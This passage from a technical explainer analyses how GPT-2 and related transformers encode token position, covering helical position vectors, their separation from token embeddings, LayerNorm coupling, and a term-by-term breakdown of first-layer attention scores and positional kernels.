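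Even these faster waves don't explain RoBERTa's sharpest heads. A head in the eighth layer has a spike exactly one token back, but the shortest wave takes more than 8 tokens to complete a cycle. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki changed the model's input to test what the spike depends on. The spike disappeared when they kept only the position vectors, and most of the positional pattern went flat when they kept only the token embeddings. When they kept both but shuffled the token embeddings, the spike stayed one token back. The spike therefore depends on some token information, but not on familiar word pairs.

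By contrast, GPT-2's position vectors have strong waves only below about 10 cycles per 512 positions in the same tests, so each cycle spans more than 51 tokens. At equal radius, a 51-token wave separates neighbours by 0.0075, far more than the slow helix but about 60 times less than the fastest clock in the table. The angles in GPT-2's heads also do not grow in proportion to frequency, so the waves do not correspond to a single lag. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki conclude that their mechanism cannot explain GPT-2 heads that focus within a few tokens.

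They did find position-dependent heads in GPT-2's lower layers. Before masking, the scores in these heads are higher for later tokens, including future ones that the mask then removes. This pattern resembles the climbing scores described above more than a rotated peak, and it doesn't require fast waves. A model without a causal mask can't use this shortcut, because scores that kept climbing would direct its attention to the end of the text.

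### Character counts in a much larger model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a similar curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It represents the number of characters so far in the current line, which the model has to compute. In text with a fixed line width, a model can predict a line break only if it tracks this count. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged an early layer's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance between these averages. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve much like a helix.

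A linear regression predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, but the model could still store the count on a curve, because a linear readout only needs some direction along which the count increases. The plot alone would be modest evidence, since averaging and PCA easily produce smooth waves. The interventions are stronger evidence. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt prediction only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

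The model also represents the line width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a character count of i aligns with a width slightly greater than i. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. This is the look-back calculation applied to characters instead of tokens. A single head's attention does not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

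Gurnee and colleagues explain the extra dimensions as a compromise between keeping counts distinct and using few dimensions. With 150 separate directions, every count would be easy to tell apart, but the code would take up far too much of the residual stream. A line takes one dimension but must either be very long or crowd its points together. Lengthening it does little to separate the points after normalisation, which gives every vector the same length and so turns the line into an arc of at most 180°. With 1,024 positions, neighbours would be less than 0.2° apart on average.

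A curve in a few dimensions can fit more distinguishable points into the same space, at the price of ripples. Suppose that points around a circle should resemble only their close neighbours. Keeping just five dimensions (a constant, one pair that goes round once and one that goes round twice) gives two points an angle x apart a similarity of

(1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x) / 5

The similarity falls from 1 to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the far side. The rise is a side effect of fitting a narrow peak into too few dimensions. Haiku's similarities show the same rebound, which grows over the first few layers as the count becomes more precise. The curve is simpler when there are fewer values to separate. For the number of characters remaining, measured up to 40, two components capture 92% of the variance.

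Haiku's curve is only a partial guide to GPT-2's, because several attention heads build Haiku's curve during each forward pass, whereas GPT-2 looks up its position vectors in a table. Haiku's line-breaking task also requires comparisons at exact offsets, and the causal mask provides no substitute for a character count.

### Testing the explanations for the bend

If position vectors depend on which relative offsets are useful, changing those offsets should change the vectors. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki tested this in RoBERTa by inserting three meaningless tokens after every real one. They reset the position vectors to random values and retrained only those. After retraining, attention concentrated on every fourth token, and the model could again fill in blanks sensibly. Useful offsets can therefore shape the position vectors a model learns, although the experiment does not show that the retrained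 vectors form a helix.

In GPT-2, however, a need for precise short offsets is unlikely to explain the coil. The coil lacks fast waves, and the neuroscience models that Luo and Love examined kept broadly the same similarity curve when trained on scrambled text, even though scrambling changes which distances are useful.

A limit on the length of the position vectors explains bending more directly. The helix with r = 1, one turn per 500 positions and a rise of 0.002 per position is about 13 units long, but when centred it stays within 1.5 units of the origin. A straight line with the same spacing would reach 6.5 units in each direction. Large differences in vector length would also let position change how much LayerNorm shrinks the token's part of the vector. Gibson argues that fairly constant lengths reduce this interference, and the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors are fairly constant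 after the early positions.

But many curves other than a helix stay within a fixed distance of the origin. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, even though the simulation included no attention heads. A single linear map can slide Haiku's whole curve along itself, but generally no such map exists for these other curves. To check whether one exists for GPT-2, one could fit a matrix that takes p_i to p_{i+k} on half the positions and test it on the other half. If the matrix failed on the second half, that would be strong evidence against rotation being the curve's purpose.

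A model can also use a curve without being able to slide it along itself. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* (2025) describes a simplified version of a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between two copies of a token. Attention first subtracts one position vector from the other. Over a short stretch the curve is nearly straight, so the difference is roughly the number of steps times the curve's local direction. Pairs of MLP neurons, each active near one point on the curve, then measure the difference along the curve's direction at that point. This works for any smooth curve that doesn't come close to itself.

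Smoothness by itself accounts for less than the PCA plots suggest. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings for ordered concepts such as months and years. For an open sequence like historical years, they assumed that similarity decays exponentially with distance and derived the size of every wave in the principal components. A wave of frequency k has variance proportional to

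1 / (1 + σ²k²)

where σ sets how slowly similarity decays. The slowest wave always comes first. These results concern words that occur together in text, and position vectors have no such counts behind them, but the algebra applies to any set of vectors with the same similarities.

A plain decay therefore fails to explain the coil in OpenAI's GPT-2 for the same reason a random walk does, though it is closer to the neuroscience models. Compressing the code into few dimensions can add ripples, as in Haiku, but like plain decay, it keeps the lowest-frequency waves first.

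The preference for a few faster frequencies in OpenAI's GPT-2 remains unexplained. Luo and Love suggest that the oscillations may help to distinguish positions far apart, and a slow helix is much better suited to that than to picking out neighbours. On the helix with one turn per 500 positions, a token 100 places from the peak scores 0.69 lower than the peak, so multiplying the scores by 10 reduces its attention weight to about a thousandth of the peak's.

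## Checking how far position and token identity stay separate at the input

GPT-2 adds position vectors to token embeddings, so an embedding that pointed partly along the helix would change its token's apparent position. In GPT-2 small this interference is mild, because the position vectors lie mostly in directions that the token embeddings hardly use. LayerNorm then reintroduces some interference by dividing both parts by one shared length.

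### Comparing the two sets of directions

The singular value decomposition can also be applied to the matrix of token embeddings. It gives 768 directions, called singular vectors, ranked by how much of the embeddings' total squared length lies along each, from the most (direction 1) to the least (direction 768).

About 30 singular directions capture nearly all of GPT-2 small's position matrix, while the token embeddings spread over far more. To compare the two, let Π be the projection onto the space that the top 30 position directions span. Each token direction v_j then gets a score

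s_j = v_jᵀ Π v_j

which is the share of its squared length that lies inside the position space. A direction wholly inside scores 1, and one at right angles to the space scores 0. The 768 scores always add up to 30, so only their distribution is informative. If the two matrices had nothing to do with each other, every score would be around 30/768, or 4%.

The actual scores are high for the directions that token embeddings use least and close to zero for most of the others. They rise slightly again among the directions that the embeddings use most.

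A single number can summarise such a comparison. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle repeats the search at right angles to the directions already found. The overlap is the average squared cosine,

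overlap = (1/d) Σ_k cos²θ_k

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For GPT-2's input the answer depends heavily on the cut-off. Token embeddings have some length along all 768 directions, so an analyst who keeps every one of them gets an overlap of 1 whatever the position vectors look like. With the top 100 token directions, two unrelated subspaces would score about 13%. The score means little without the number of directions and the chance level beside it.

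Both measures also ignore how heavily the tokens use each direction. This matters because a slight overlap with a heavily used direction can do more harm than a complete overlap with a lightly used one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tokens have 80%, 19% and 1% of their squared length along three directions, and that position uses only the third, which holds 1%. Tilting position's direction by 10° towards the first raises the share of the tokens' squared length along it from 1% to 3.4%.

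### The bump among the busiest token directions

The small overlap with the leading singular directions is still unexplained, but the average token embedding is a plausible cause. The decomposition above doesn't subtract this average, which is unusually long in GPT-2 small, and the first singular direction points almost exactly along it. The average is also large in many of the coordinates where position vectors are most active, even though token embeddings differ little there.

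If this is the cause, the overlap comes from an offset that all tokens share. Such an offset cannot help distinguish one token from another, and it moves every position vector by the same amount, so it does not change the helix's shape. Repeating the comparison after subtracting the average token embedding would test this explanation. If it is correct, the bump should largely disappear.

### Separate coordinates as well as separate directions

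GPT-2's leading position directions have most of their length in about 40 of the 768 coordinates, and token embeddings vary less in those coordinates than in the others. Orthogonality doesn't require this difference, since two sets of vectors can be orthogonal while using all the same coordinates, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Counts of the coordinates that position uses range from about 40 to about 200, depending on how small a value must be to be treated as zero.

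Using separate coordinates for position and token identity has a practical benefit, because LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. With weights of 2 and 1, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the angle between them shrinks from 90° to 53°. Vectors that use different coordinates stay at right angles whatever the weights. In GPT-2 small, the first LayerNorm has lower weights on the position-heavy coordinates, so its effect on the angles isn't negligible. Robustness to these weights may be one reason that training produced separate coordinates. However, orthogonal directions that share coordinates would also have kept the two signals apart before the weights were applied, and the preference for separate coordinates has no established explanation.

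### Why adding can work like concatenating

A designer worried about interference might reserve 40 numbers for position and the other 728 for the token, and write them side by side. Adding gives the same result when the two vectors occupy different coordinates:

(e, 0) + (0, p) = (e, p)

Orthogonal subspaces also keep position and token identity separate, since a rotation can align them with separate sets of coordinates and the next learned matrix can absorb that rotation. A head's query matrix can then extract position and discard token identity, or do the reverse.

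A matrix can cancel one subspace and keep some of the other even if the two aren't at right angles, as long as they meet only at the origin. But it can keep only the component perpendicular to the subspace it cancels. For a position direction 10° away from a token direction, that component is 17% of the original length, and a head that amplifies it to full strength also amplifies every error in it about sixfold.

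GPT-2's token embeddings have nonzero components in the position directions, which mainly blurs fine distinctions between positions. Suppose positions lie on a hypothetical helix with a radius of 3 and one turn every 500 positions, so that neighbours are 0.038 apart. A token embedding of length 4 with a cosine of 0.1 to the curve's tangent adds 0.4 along that direction, shifting the apparent position by about 11 places. A shift of this size would disrupt a head that attends to the previous token, but not one that depends only on rough position in the text.

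Changing the embeddings and measuring the model's loss gives more direct evidence of separation than measuring angles does. GPT-2 small predicts text almost as well when all but the 60 most active coordinates of its position vectors are set to zero. Removing the token embeddings from the 30 or so coordinates where position is strongest even lowers the loss slightly.

Training probably missed this improvement because GPT-2 uses one matrix for two jobs. The same 768 numbers represent a token at the input and help to score it as a prediction at the output. Keeping token information out of the position coordinates helps at the input, but those coordinates provide useful extra capacity at the output. Training had to find one compromise for both uses, whereas the experiment changed only the input copy. Removing token information from many more coordinates does raise the loss, so the boundary between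 position and token identity is gradual.

The first layer's weights show the same separation. Its query and key matrices respond strongly to the top few position directions. The MLP's input weights respond mostly to the main token directions and only weakly to the position directions, so the MLP processes a token's embedding in much the same way at every position. The near-orthogonality also continues in later layers, according to *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023).

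### What small cosines do and do not establish

Gibson compared individual vectors and found that no token embedding in GPT-2 has a cosine above about 0.15 with any position vector. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured covariances across the 768 coordinates. The average absolute covariance between a token embedding and a position vector is 1/46 of the average variance of a token embedding. For a token embedding of length 4 and a position vector of length 3, that ratio corresponds to a cosine of about 0.03.

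Random vectors would have cosines about as small as these. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.03, and the largest value between one fixed vector and 50,257 random ones would typically be near 0.15. Small cosines therefore can't show that training pushed position and token identity apart. The case for that depends on the subspace comparison, where chance would spread the overlap evenly, and on the loss experiments.

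The cosines are still useful as a limit on the interference, whatever produced them. The length of the sum obeys

|e + p|² = |e|² + |p|² + 2|e||p| cos θ

If the vectors have lengths 4 and 3 and are at right angles, their sum has length 5. A cosine of 0.15 between them raises this to 5.3, and a cosine of −0.15 lowers it to 4.6. Treating the vectors as exactly orthogonal thus gets the length wrong by about 7% at worst.

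### How LayerNorm couples orthogonal vectors

Even perfectly orthogonal vectors affect each other once LayerNorm has acted on their sum. Suppose that both e and p already have a mean of zero across their coordinates. The standard deviation of x = e + p is then |x|/√768, and dividing by it gives

LN(e + p) = √768 · (e + p) / |e + p|

before the learned weights and bias. Orthogonality removes the term with cos θ from the denominator, which leaves

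|e + p| = √(|e|² + |p|²)

LayerNorm divides the token embedding and the position vector by the same standard deviation, so the length of each still affects the scale of the other. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) splits attention into token and position terms. For the same reason, this split is exact for models without LayerNorm but only approximate for models with it.

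The table shows this calculation for invented lengths and orthogonal vectors, omitting the constant √768. The last two columns give each part's length after the division.

| Token length | Position length | Shared length | Token part after | Position part after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.8 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
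| 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

When a token embedding of length 4 is added to an orthogonal position vector and the sum is scaled to unit length, the token component has length 0.80 if the position vector has length 3 and 0.37 if it has length 10. The component's direction within the token subspace is the same in both cases, so a test that measured only angles would find perfect separation in each.

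### Why steady lengths limit the coupling

If all position vectors had the same length C, the denominator would be √(|e|² + C²), and the strength of the token part after LayerNorm would not depend on the token's position. GPT-2 comes close to this after roughly the first 100 positions, and the remaining variation has little effect. In the table, lengthening the position vector by 10% weakens the token part by less than 4%.

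Gibson suggests that the same pressure should apply to any other position-like code a model builds, such as a count of sentences or paragraphs. If each code has a constant length and they are all orthogonal, the shared length becomes

√(|content|² + C₁² + C₂² + C₃²)

and still depends only on the content. This is a prediction about what training should favour in models without position vectors too, and measurements of GPT-2's position matrix can't confirm it.

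The strength of the position signal depends noticeably on the token, but a token's strength depends little on its position. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found that changing the token at a fixed position changes the shared length by up to about 20% either way. With the token fixed, the length changes only slowly from one position to the next. Rare tokens weaken the position signal most, because they tend to have longer embeddings. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and its embedding's variance.

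To measure how much this matters for attention, Gibson replaced the exact keys with a sum of a token part and a position part. The position part uses one typical value C for the length of every token embedding, ignoring the 20% variation. To keep the resulting error small, the position part contains only the difference p_i − p_n instead of p_i, where n is the query position, and p_n goes into the token part. Most first-layer heads attend mainly to the previous 50 tokens, where this difference is small, so a 20% error in scaling it has little effect.

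In six first-layer heads of GPT-2 small, the approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to different positions on texts from OpenWebText. This figure includes the errors from both the imperfect right angles and the lengths. A 5% shift is probably tolerable for heads that average over many tokens, but it could matter more for a head whose output depends on one particular token.

### Where separation comes closest to failing

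If position and token identity are separate at the input, three testable predictions follow. First, once the average token embedding is subtracted, the 30 position directions should hold much less than 4% of the variation among tokens, which is roughly what 30 random directions would hold. Second, removing the token embeddings' components along the position directions should hurt the model's performance only slightly. Third, a given token's contribution should have about the same size after LayerNorm at every position. If the first two predictions clearly failed, that would mean position and token identity occupy the same directions. The third could fail even if the position and token directions were exactly orthogonal, but its failure would rule out treating the two parts as independent inputs to attention.

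Position 0 fails the third test. Kamoda and colleagues found that its vector has exceptionally high variance, which makes it much longer than the others, and they interpret this as a switch that can raise attention to the first token. The long vector shrinks the token embedding at position 0, as in the table's fourth row. Comparing a word at the start of one text with the same word in the middle of another therefore mixes a change of scale with any real difference. Putting a marker token at the front, so that the text starts at position 1, avoids most of this problem.

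*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes LayerNorm, including its division, from GPT-2 models up to the XL size. In the resulting medium-sized model, the activations at position 0 no longer have much larger norms than the rest. Removing LayerNorm eliminates the coupling that the division creates between position and token identity for every token at once, but the model's weights also change, so results need to be checked on the original model.

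Positions 1 to about 99 are a milder exception that is easy to overlook. Interpretability experiments often use single sentences or short prompts, which fall entirely within this range, but the measurements of steady lengths come from later positions. The near-zero vector at position 1023 causes the opposite problem to position 0's. The token comes through at almost full strength, as in the table's last row, with hardly any position signal. This affects only texts that fill the whole context.

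The token whose embedding has the largest cosine with a position vector is a glitch token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) defines glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from the training text. Because the model has seldom or never received these tokens as input, training provided little signal for separating their embeddings from the position vectors.

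Their closeness to the average embedding suggests a more specific cause. Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured how far each of GPT-2 small's token embeddings lies from the average. The mean distance is 3.39, but glitch tokens such as "externalToEVA" and "quickShip" are only about 1.53 away, closer than almost any other token. An embedding near the average consists largely of the offset that all tokens share, and that offset is partly in the position coordinates. Glitch tokens would then have larger cosines with position because the shared offset makes up more of their embeddings. Recomputing the cosines after subtracting the average would test this.

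The explanation may not extend to GPT-2 XL, where Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens among those farthest from the average. In GPT-2 small, the glitch tokens are a weak counterexample anyway, because they almost never occur in ordinary text. Rare but real tokens with long embeddings are more likely to affect an experiment. Tests based on angles don't detect this extra length, but it makes the position component smaller after the division. Prompts full of unusual names can therefore carry a weaker position signal than prompts of common words at the same positions.

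## Splitting first-layer attention into position and token parts

GPT-2's first layer receives only a token embedding plus a position vector at each place in the text, so anyone with the model's weights can expand the layer's attention scores algebraically and see how much of each score comes from position. Kamoda and colleagues did this to study detokenization, in which a model's early layers reassemble words that the tokenizer split. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". A head that reassembles the word has to attend from "iens" to a token that is both nearby and a good fit, and the expansion puts nearness and fit into separate terms.

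### From one score to six terms

The raw score is q_i · k_j, where i is the current position and j is the position it attends to. Some simplifications leave the attention weights unchanged. LayerNorm's centring and learned weights are fixed linear operations, so they can go into the query and key matrices, and its learned bias can go into the query and key biases. The key bias then drops out altogether, because its product with the query is the same for every j, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores. That leaves

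s_ij = x_iᵀ W x_j + bᵀ x_j

Here W = W_Q W_Kᵀ combines the head's query and key matrices, and b = W_K b_Q comes from its query bias. The vector x_i is (e_i + p_i)/σ_i, where e_i is the embedding of the token at position i and σ_i is LayerNorm's divisor, the standard deviation of e_i + p_i. Substituting this at both positions gives

s_ij = (e_iᵀWe_j + p_iᵀWp_j + p_iᵀWe_j + e_iᵀWp_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (bᵀe_j + bᵀp_j) / σ_j

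The head divides this score by 8 and takes the softmax, as before. Each of the six terms has its own job:

| Term | Formula | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | e_iᵀWe_j / (σ_i σ_j) | raises it when the two tokens match in the way the head looks for |
| Position–position | p_iᵀWp_j / (σ_i σ_j) | raises it for certain pairs of positions |
| Position–token | p_iᵀWe_j / (σ_i σ_j) | favours certain attended tokens, depending on the current position |
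| Token–position | e_iᵀWp_j / (σ_i σ_j) | favours certain attended positions, depending on the current token |
| Token alone | bᵀe_j / σ_j | favours certain attended tokens, whatever the current token or position |
| Position alone | bᵀp_j / σ_j | favours certain attended positions, whatever the current token or position |

The expansion is exact, but the divisors still depend on both position and token identity. A current token whose embedding has a large norm raises σ_i, which shrinks the position–position term but does not change the position-alone term.

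The mixed terms may be large even though token embeddings and position vectors are nearly at right angles, because W could turn a position direction into a token direction before the dot product. Whether the mixed terms matter depends on what each head learned, so it has to be measured.

### A worked example

Suppose a head at "iens" can attend to " the", " sap" and "iens" itself, three neighbouring tokens in the middle of a text. The scores below are invented and include a strong match between " sap" and "iens".

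| Term | " the" | " sap" | "iens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token–token | −8 | 24 | 0 |
| Position–position | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Position–token | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Token–position | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Token alone | −12 | 4 | 4 |
| Position alone | −20 | −18 | −16 |
| Total | −27 | 25 | 3 |
| Attention weight | 0.1% | 93.9% | 6.0% |

The two purely positional rows alone would give "iens" 46% of the attention, " sap" 32% and " the" 22%. They restrict attention to these nearby tokens, and the token–token term favors " sap" among them. Without that term, the weight on " sap" falls from 94% to 42%. Removing both mixed terms changes no weight by more than one percentage point. The token–position row has no effect here because it adds the same amount to every score.

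### How the first layer favours recent tokens

In GPT-2 small, the position-alone term rises almost linearly with j. Combined with the causal mask, this favours the most recent tokens, much as ALiBi's distance penalty does. On an ideal helix, a head would produce such a term if b pointed along the axis, because height increases steadily with position.

The position–position term is wavy. For a current position of 500, it rises and falls as j moves back through the text, but it too is high for nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and took the softmax, which left most of the weight on recent tokens and almost no trace of the waves. The waves disappear because the softmax exponentiates the scores. A distant crest 40 points below the peak is 5 points below it after division by 8, so it gets e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the peak's weight.

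Together, these two terms help to explain the climbing scores that Yamamoto and Matsuzaki had found in GPT-2's lower layers.

*Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* plots the position-alone term across the first layer's heads and finds the same preference for close tokens. The term exists only because GPT-2's queries have a learned bias. Kamoda and colleagues point out that newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no such bias, so their expansion would lack both terms that depend on the attended position alone.

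### Word fragments and duplicate tokens

The token–token term can be computed for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. In head 7 (counting from 0), the best match for "iens" among all 50,257 tokens is " sap" (as in "sapiens"), followed by "Al" (as in "Aliens"). The head also matches "yo" with "Tok", " Einstein" with " Albert" and " Korea" with " North".

Hand-picked examples like these could make a head look better than it is, so Kamoda and colleagues also scored all 12 heads against counts of adjacent token pairs in OpenWebText. For each current token, they ranked the vocabulary by the token–token term and checked whether the tokens that often come directly before the current token ranked high. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 has the highest average, 0.88.

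Head 1 scores only 0.40. Its token–token term is highest when the two tokens are identical, which doesn't help join "iens" to " sap". But a single identical token at the top of a list of 50,257 would barely lower the AUROC, so the rest of head 1's ranking must also be unfavourable. A plausible reason is that tokens with similar embeddings also match each other, and similar words seldom follow one another directly.

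A high AUROC doesn't show what determines when a head joins tokens. Most common words are single tokens and need no reassembly, so something should weaken the head's attention to its neighbours in those cases. Kamoda and colleagues leave identifying that mechanism to future work.

### Comparing the prediction with real attention

To test the positional terms, Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on OpenWebText and averaged the first layer's attention from position 500. Head 7's average closely follows the curve that the two purely positional terms predict. Head 1 attends mostly to the current token, a pattern those terms do not predict.

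The failure comes from the size of head 1's token–token term. In a sample of token pairs, this term ranges from −47 to 127, while the position–position term stays between −40 and 0 over most of the text. After division by 8, the strongest matches add about 16 to the exponent, while position can change it by only about 5. If "iens" in the worked example had a token–token score of 100 with itself and 0 with the others, it would receive more than 99.99% of the attention.

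Averaging also affects the two heads differently. In head 7, the tokens that match a given token best occur at various distances, or not at all, so their effects largely even out over many texts. In head 1, the current token is its own best match and is always at distance zero, so averaging does not remove its effect. Head 7's good fit therefore describes its average behaviour, and in a particular sentence a matching fragment can still outweigh a nearer token.

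Kamoda and colleagues then subtracted each of the six terms in turn, recomputed the softmax and measured the change in attention with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Attention changed least when they removed either of the two mixed terms. So position and token identity stay largely separate in the first layer's scores, as they are in its input, even though W could have combined them.

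The token-alone term had a large effect. In head 7, its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so the head tends to attend more to rare tokens at any position. In head 1, the correlation is −0.31. Rare tokens have longer embeddings, but LayerNorm removes nearly all of the differences in length when applied to the embeddings alone, so the preference for rare tokens must come mostly from the directions of their embeddings. If an experiment's prompts put rare names early and common words late, this preference could easily look like an effect of position.

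### The two ends of the context

Position 0 breaks the smooth pattern because its position vector is much longer than the others, which makes its divisor σ_0 large for every token. The score at position 0 is negative before the division, so dividing it by a large number brings it closer to zero and raises it relative to other negative scores.

For example, a score might be −4 before the division, with a token embedding of length 4. With an ordinary position vector of length 3, the divisor is 0.18 and the score becomes −22. With a position vector of length 10, the divisor is 0.39 and the score becomes −10. After the division by 8, this 12-point difference makes the attention weight more than four times as large with the longer position vector.

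This boost is the switch that Kamoda and colleagues describe. All 12 heads share it because it is built into LayerNorm, but in some heads its effect fades as the text grows. In those heads, the position-alone term for recent tokens rises above the score at position 0, so the softmax gives the first token little weight. By position 500, the positional terms in head 7 no longer favour the first token. The much stronger sink in deeper layers has an additional cause.

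At the other end of the context, the curves of position–position scores for queries at positions 1019 to 1022 are nearly identical, while the curve for position 1023 is flat and close to zero. This supports the explanation that training barely changed the last position vector.

### Positional kernels

Gibson groups the same ingredients differently. For a given query, three of the six terms vary with the attended position (position–position, token–position and position alone), and the other three vary with the attended token. Gibson combines the positional ones into a single curve, the positional kernel:

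kernel_i(j) = exp(q_i · P_ij / 8) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · P_im / 8)

P_ij is the positional part of the key. The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. A factor c_i(j) = exp(q_i · E_ij / 8), in which E_ij is the token part of the key, then adjusts the weight for the token actually there:

a_ij = kernel_i(j) c_i(j) / Σ_{m ≤ i} kernel_i(m) c_i(m)

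The worked example shows how the two combine:

| | " the" | " sap" | "iens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.219 | 0.318 | 0.463 |
| Token factor | 0.093 | 42.5 | 1.87 |
| Product | 0.020 | 13.5 | 0.87 |
| Attention weight | 0.1% | 93.9% | 6.0% |

The split into E and P is the approximation described earlier, which typically moves about 5% of the attention. That figure comes from six heads that all spread their attention widely, so the error may be different for heads with narrower attention.

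Every kernel in GPT-2 small's first layer is one of three types. Local kernels put most of their weight on about the last five tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread their weight over roughly the last 50, and near-uniform kernels weight all preceding tokens almost equally.

The kernels depend only weakly on the current token. This agrees with the removal test, because the current token affects a kernel's shape mainly through the token–position term, one of the two terms whose removal mattered least. As the current position changes, the kernel mostly shifts with it, so a head that attends most to the last five tokens at position 200 also does so at position 600. Token pairs like " sap" and "iens" can therefore get a similar representation wherever they occur.

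*Positional kernels of attention heads* (2025) lists the type of each head and measures its spread with an effective token count,

1 / Σ_j kernel_i(j)²

leaving out the first few positions, where sinks would distort it. A kernel that spreads its weight equally over m tokens has a count of m. If the weight halves with every step back, the count is 3, and if it falls by 2% per step, the count is about 99.

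Putting the kernel types beside the AUROC scores separates heads that look for likely neighbours from heads that look nearby:

| Head | AUROC (Kamoda and colleagues) | Kernel (*Positional kernels of attention heads*) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | local |
| 11 | 0.81 | near-uniform |
| 6 | 0.79 | slowly decaying |
| 0 | 0.73 | slowly decaying |
| 4 | 0.69 | local |
| 3 | 0.63 | local |
| 10 | 0.62 | slowly decaying |
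| 2 | 0.55 | slowly decaying |
| 8 | 0.44 | slowly decaying |
| 1 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
| 9 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
| 5 | 0.29 | near-uniform |

Head 7 is the only one with both a local kernel and an AUROC above 0.7, which makes it the best candidate for joining word fragments. Head 11 has almost as high an AUROC but barely favors nearby tokens. Words that often come directly before a token probably also tend to occur elsewhere in the same text, so a head that attends to distant related words could also have a high AUROC. Heads 5 and 11 also show that the preference for recent tokens isn't equally strong across the layer.

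Kernels also distinguish heads that attend to the same kind of token at different ranges. Earlier work identified heads 1, 5 and 10 as duplicate-token heads, which attend to previous copies of the current token. Heads 1 and 10 give more weight to nearby copies, whereas head 5 gives a copy hundreds of tokens back almost as much weight as a recent one.

Duplicate-token heads also move position vectors from one place in the text to another. As *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* works out, if such a head puts all its attention on copies of one token, the average it takes is approximately

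scale × (e + Σ_j w_j p_j)

where w_j is the weight on the copy at position j. The head's value and output matrices then transform this average. The embedding e adds little information, since the current position already has the same token, but the weighted position vectors carry information about where the copies are. With equal weights on copies at positions 100 and 300, the positional part is (p_100 + p_300)/2. Some neurons in the first layer's MLP then use this information, and the distance calculation described earlier needs the same ingredient.

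### Heads that average over the context

Six of the slowly decaying heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) are simple enough that Gibson approximates their combined output as one weighted average over the preceding tokens. A token's contribution depends on which token it is and roughly how far back it is, but not on the tokens around it. If the weight falls by 2% per step, a token ten positions further back counts 82% as much.

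The approximation works because the denominator in the attention formula hardly changes within a text. The kernel's weights sum to 1, so the denominator is itself a weighted average of the token factors. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, its variance would satisfy

Var(denominator) ≤ Σ_j kernel_i(j)² × Var(token factor)

With an effective token count of 100, the denominator's standard deviation is at most 10% of the token factor's standard deviation. With a count of 3, the limit is 58%, so the same shortcut doesn't suit local heads. Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson also checked the denominators on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, with " the" as the current token. The denominators clustered around a common value, more tightly for some heads than for others. They varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, which weight very common words differently from other words. Computer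 code produced outliers. For ordinary prose, *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates an error of at most 25% for the worst heads.

Fixing the denominators at values from a single calibration text let Gibson calculate how much each vocabulary token pushes each of the first layer's 3,072 MLP neurons up or down. More than a hundred neurons were sensitive to the surrounding text, including to topics absent from the calibration text. Neuron 704, for example, separates Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as " colour", " BBC" and " £" push it up, and " color", " Texas" and " mom" push it down.

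Neuron 704 activates most on lists of prices in pounds, so someone who looked only at those texts would probably call it a currency neuron. Calculating from the weights avoids that mistake because it covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that lower the activation. The calculation is less reliable for exact values. For example, for a neuron that responds to religious text, the approximation follows the activation's overall trend but is often off by about 0.5 at individual positions.

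These heads are also weaker near the start of a text. When the sequence begins with an end-of-text marker, as it often does in experiments, the marker takes a large share of their attention for the first 50 or so tokens. A neuron that responds to British spelling can therefore become more active as the text goes on, even if the spelling is equally British throughout. Its activation would then correlate with position, although the position vectors don't contribute to it directly.

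### Where the split stops being exact

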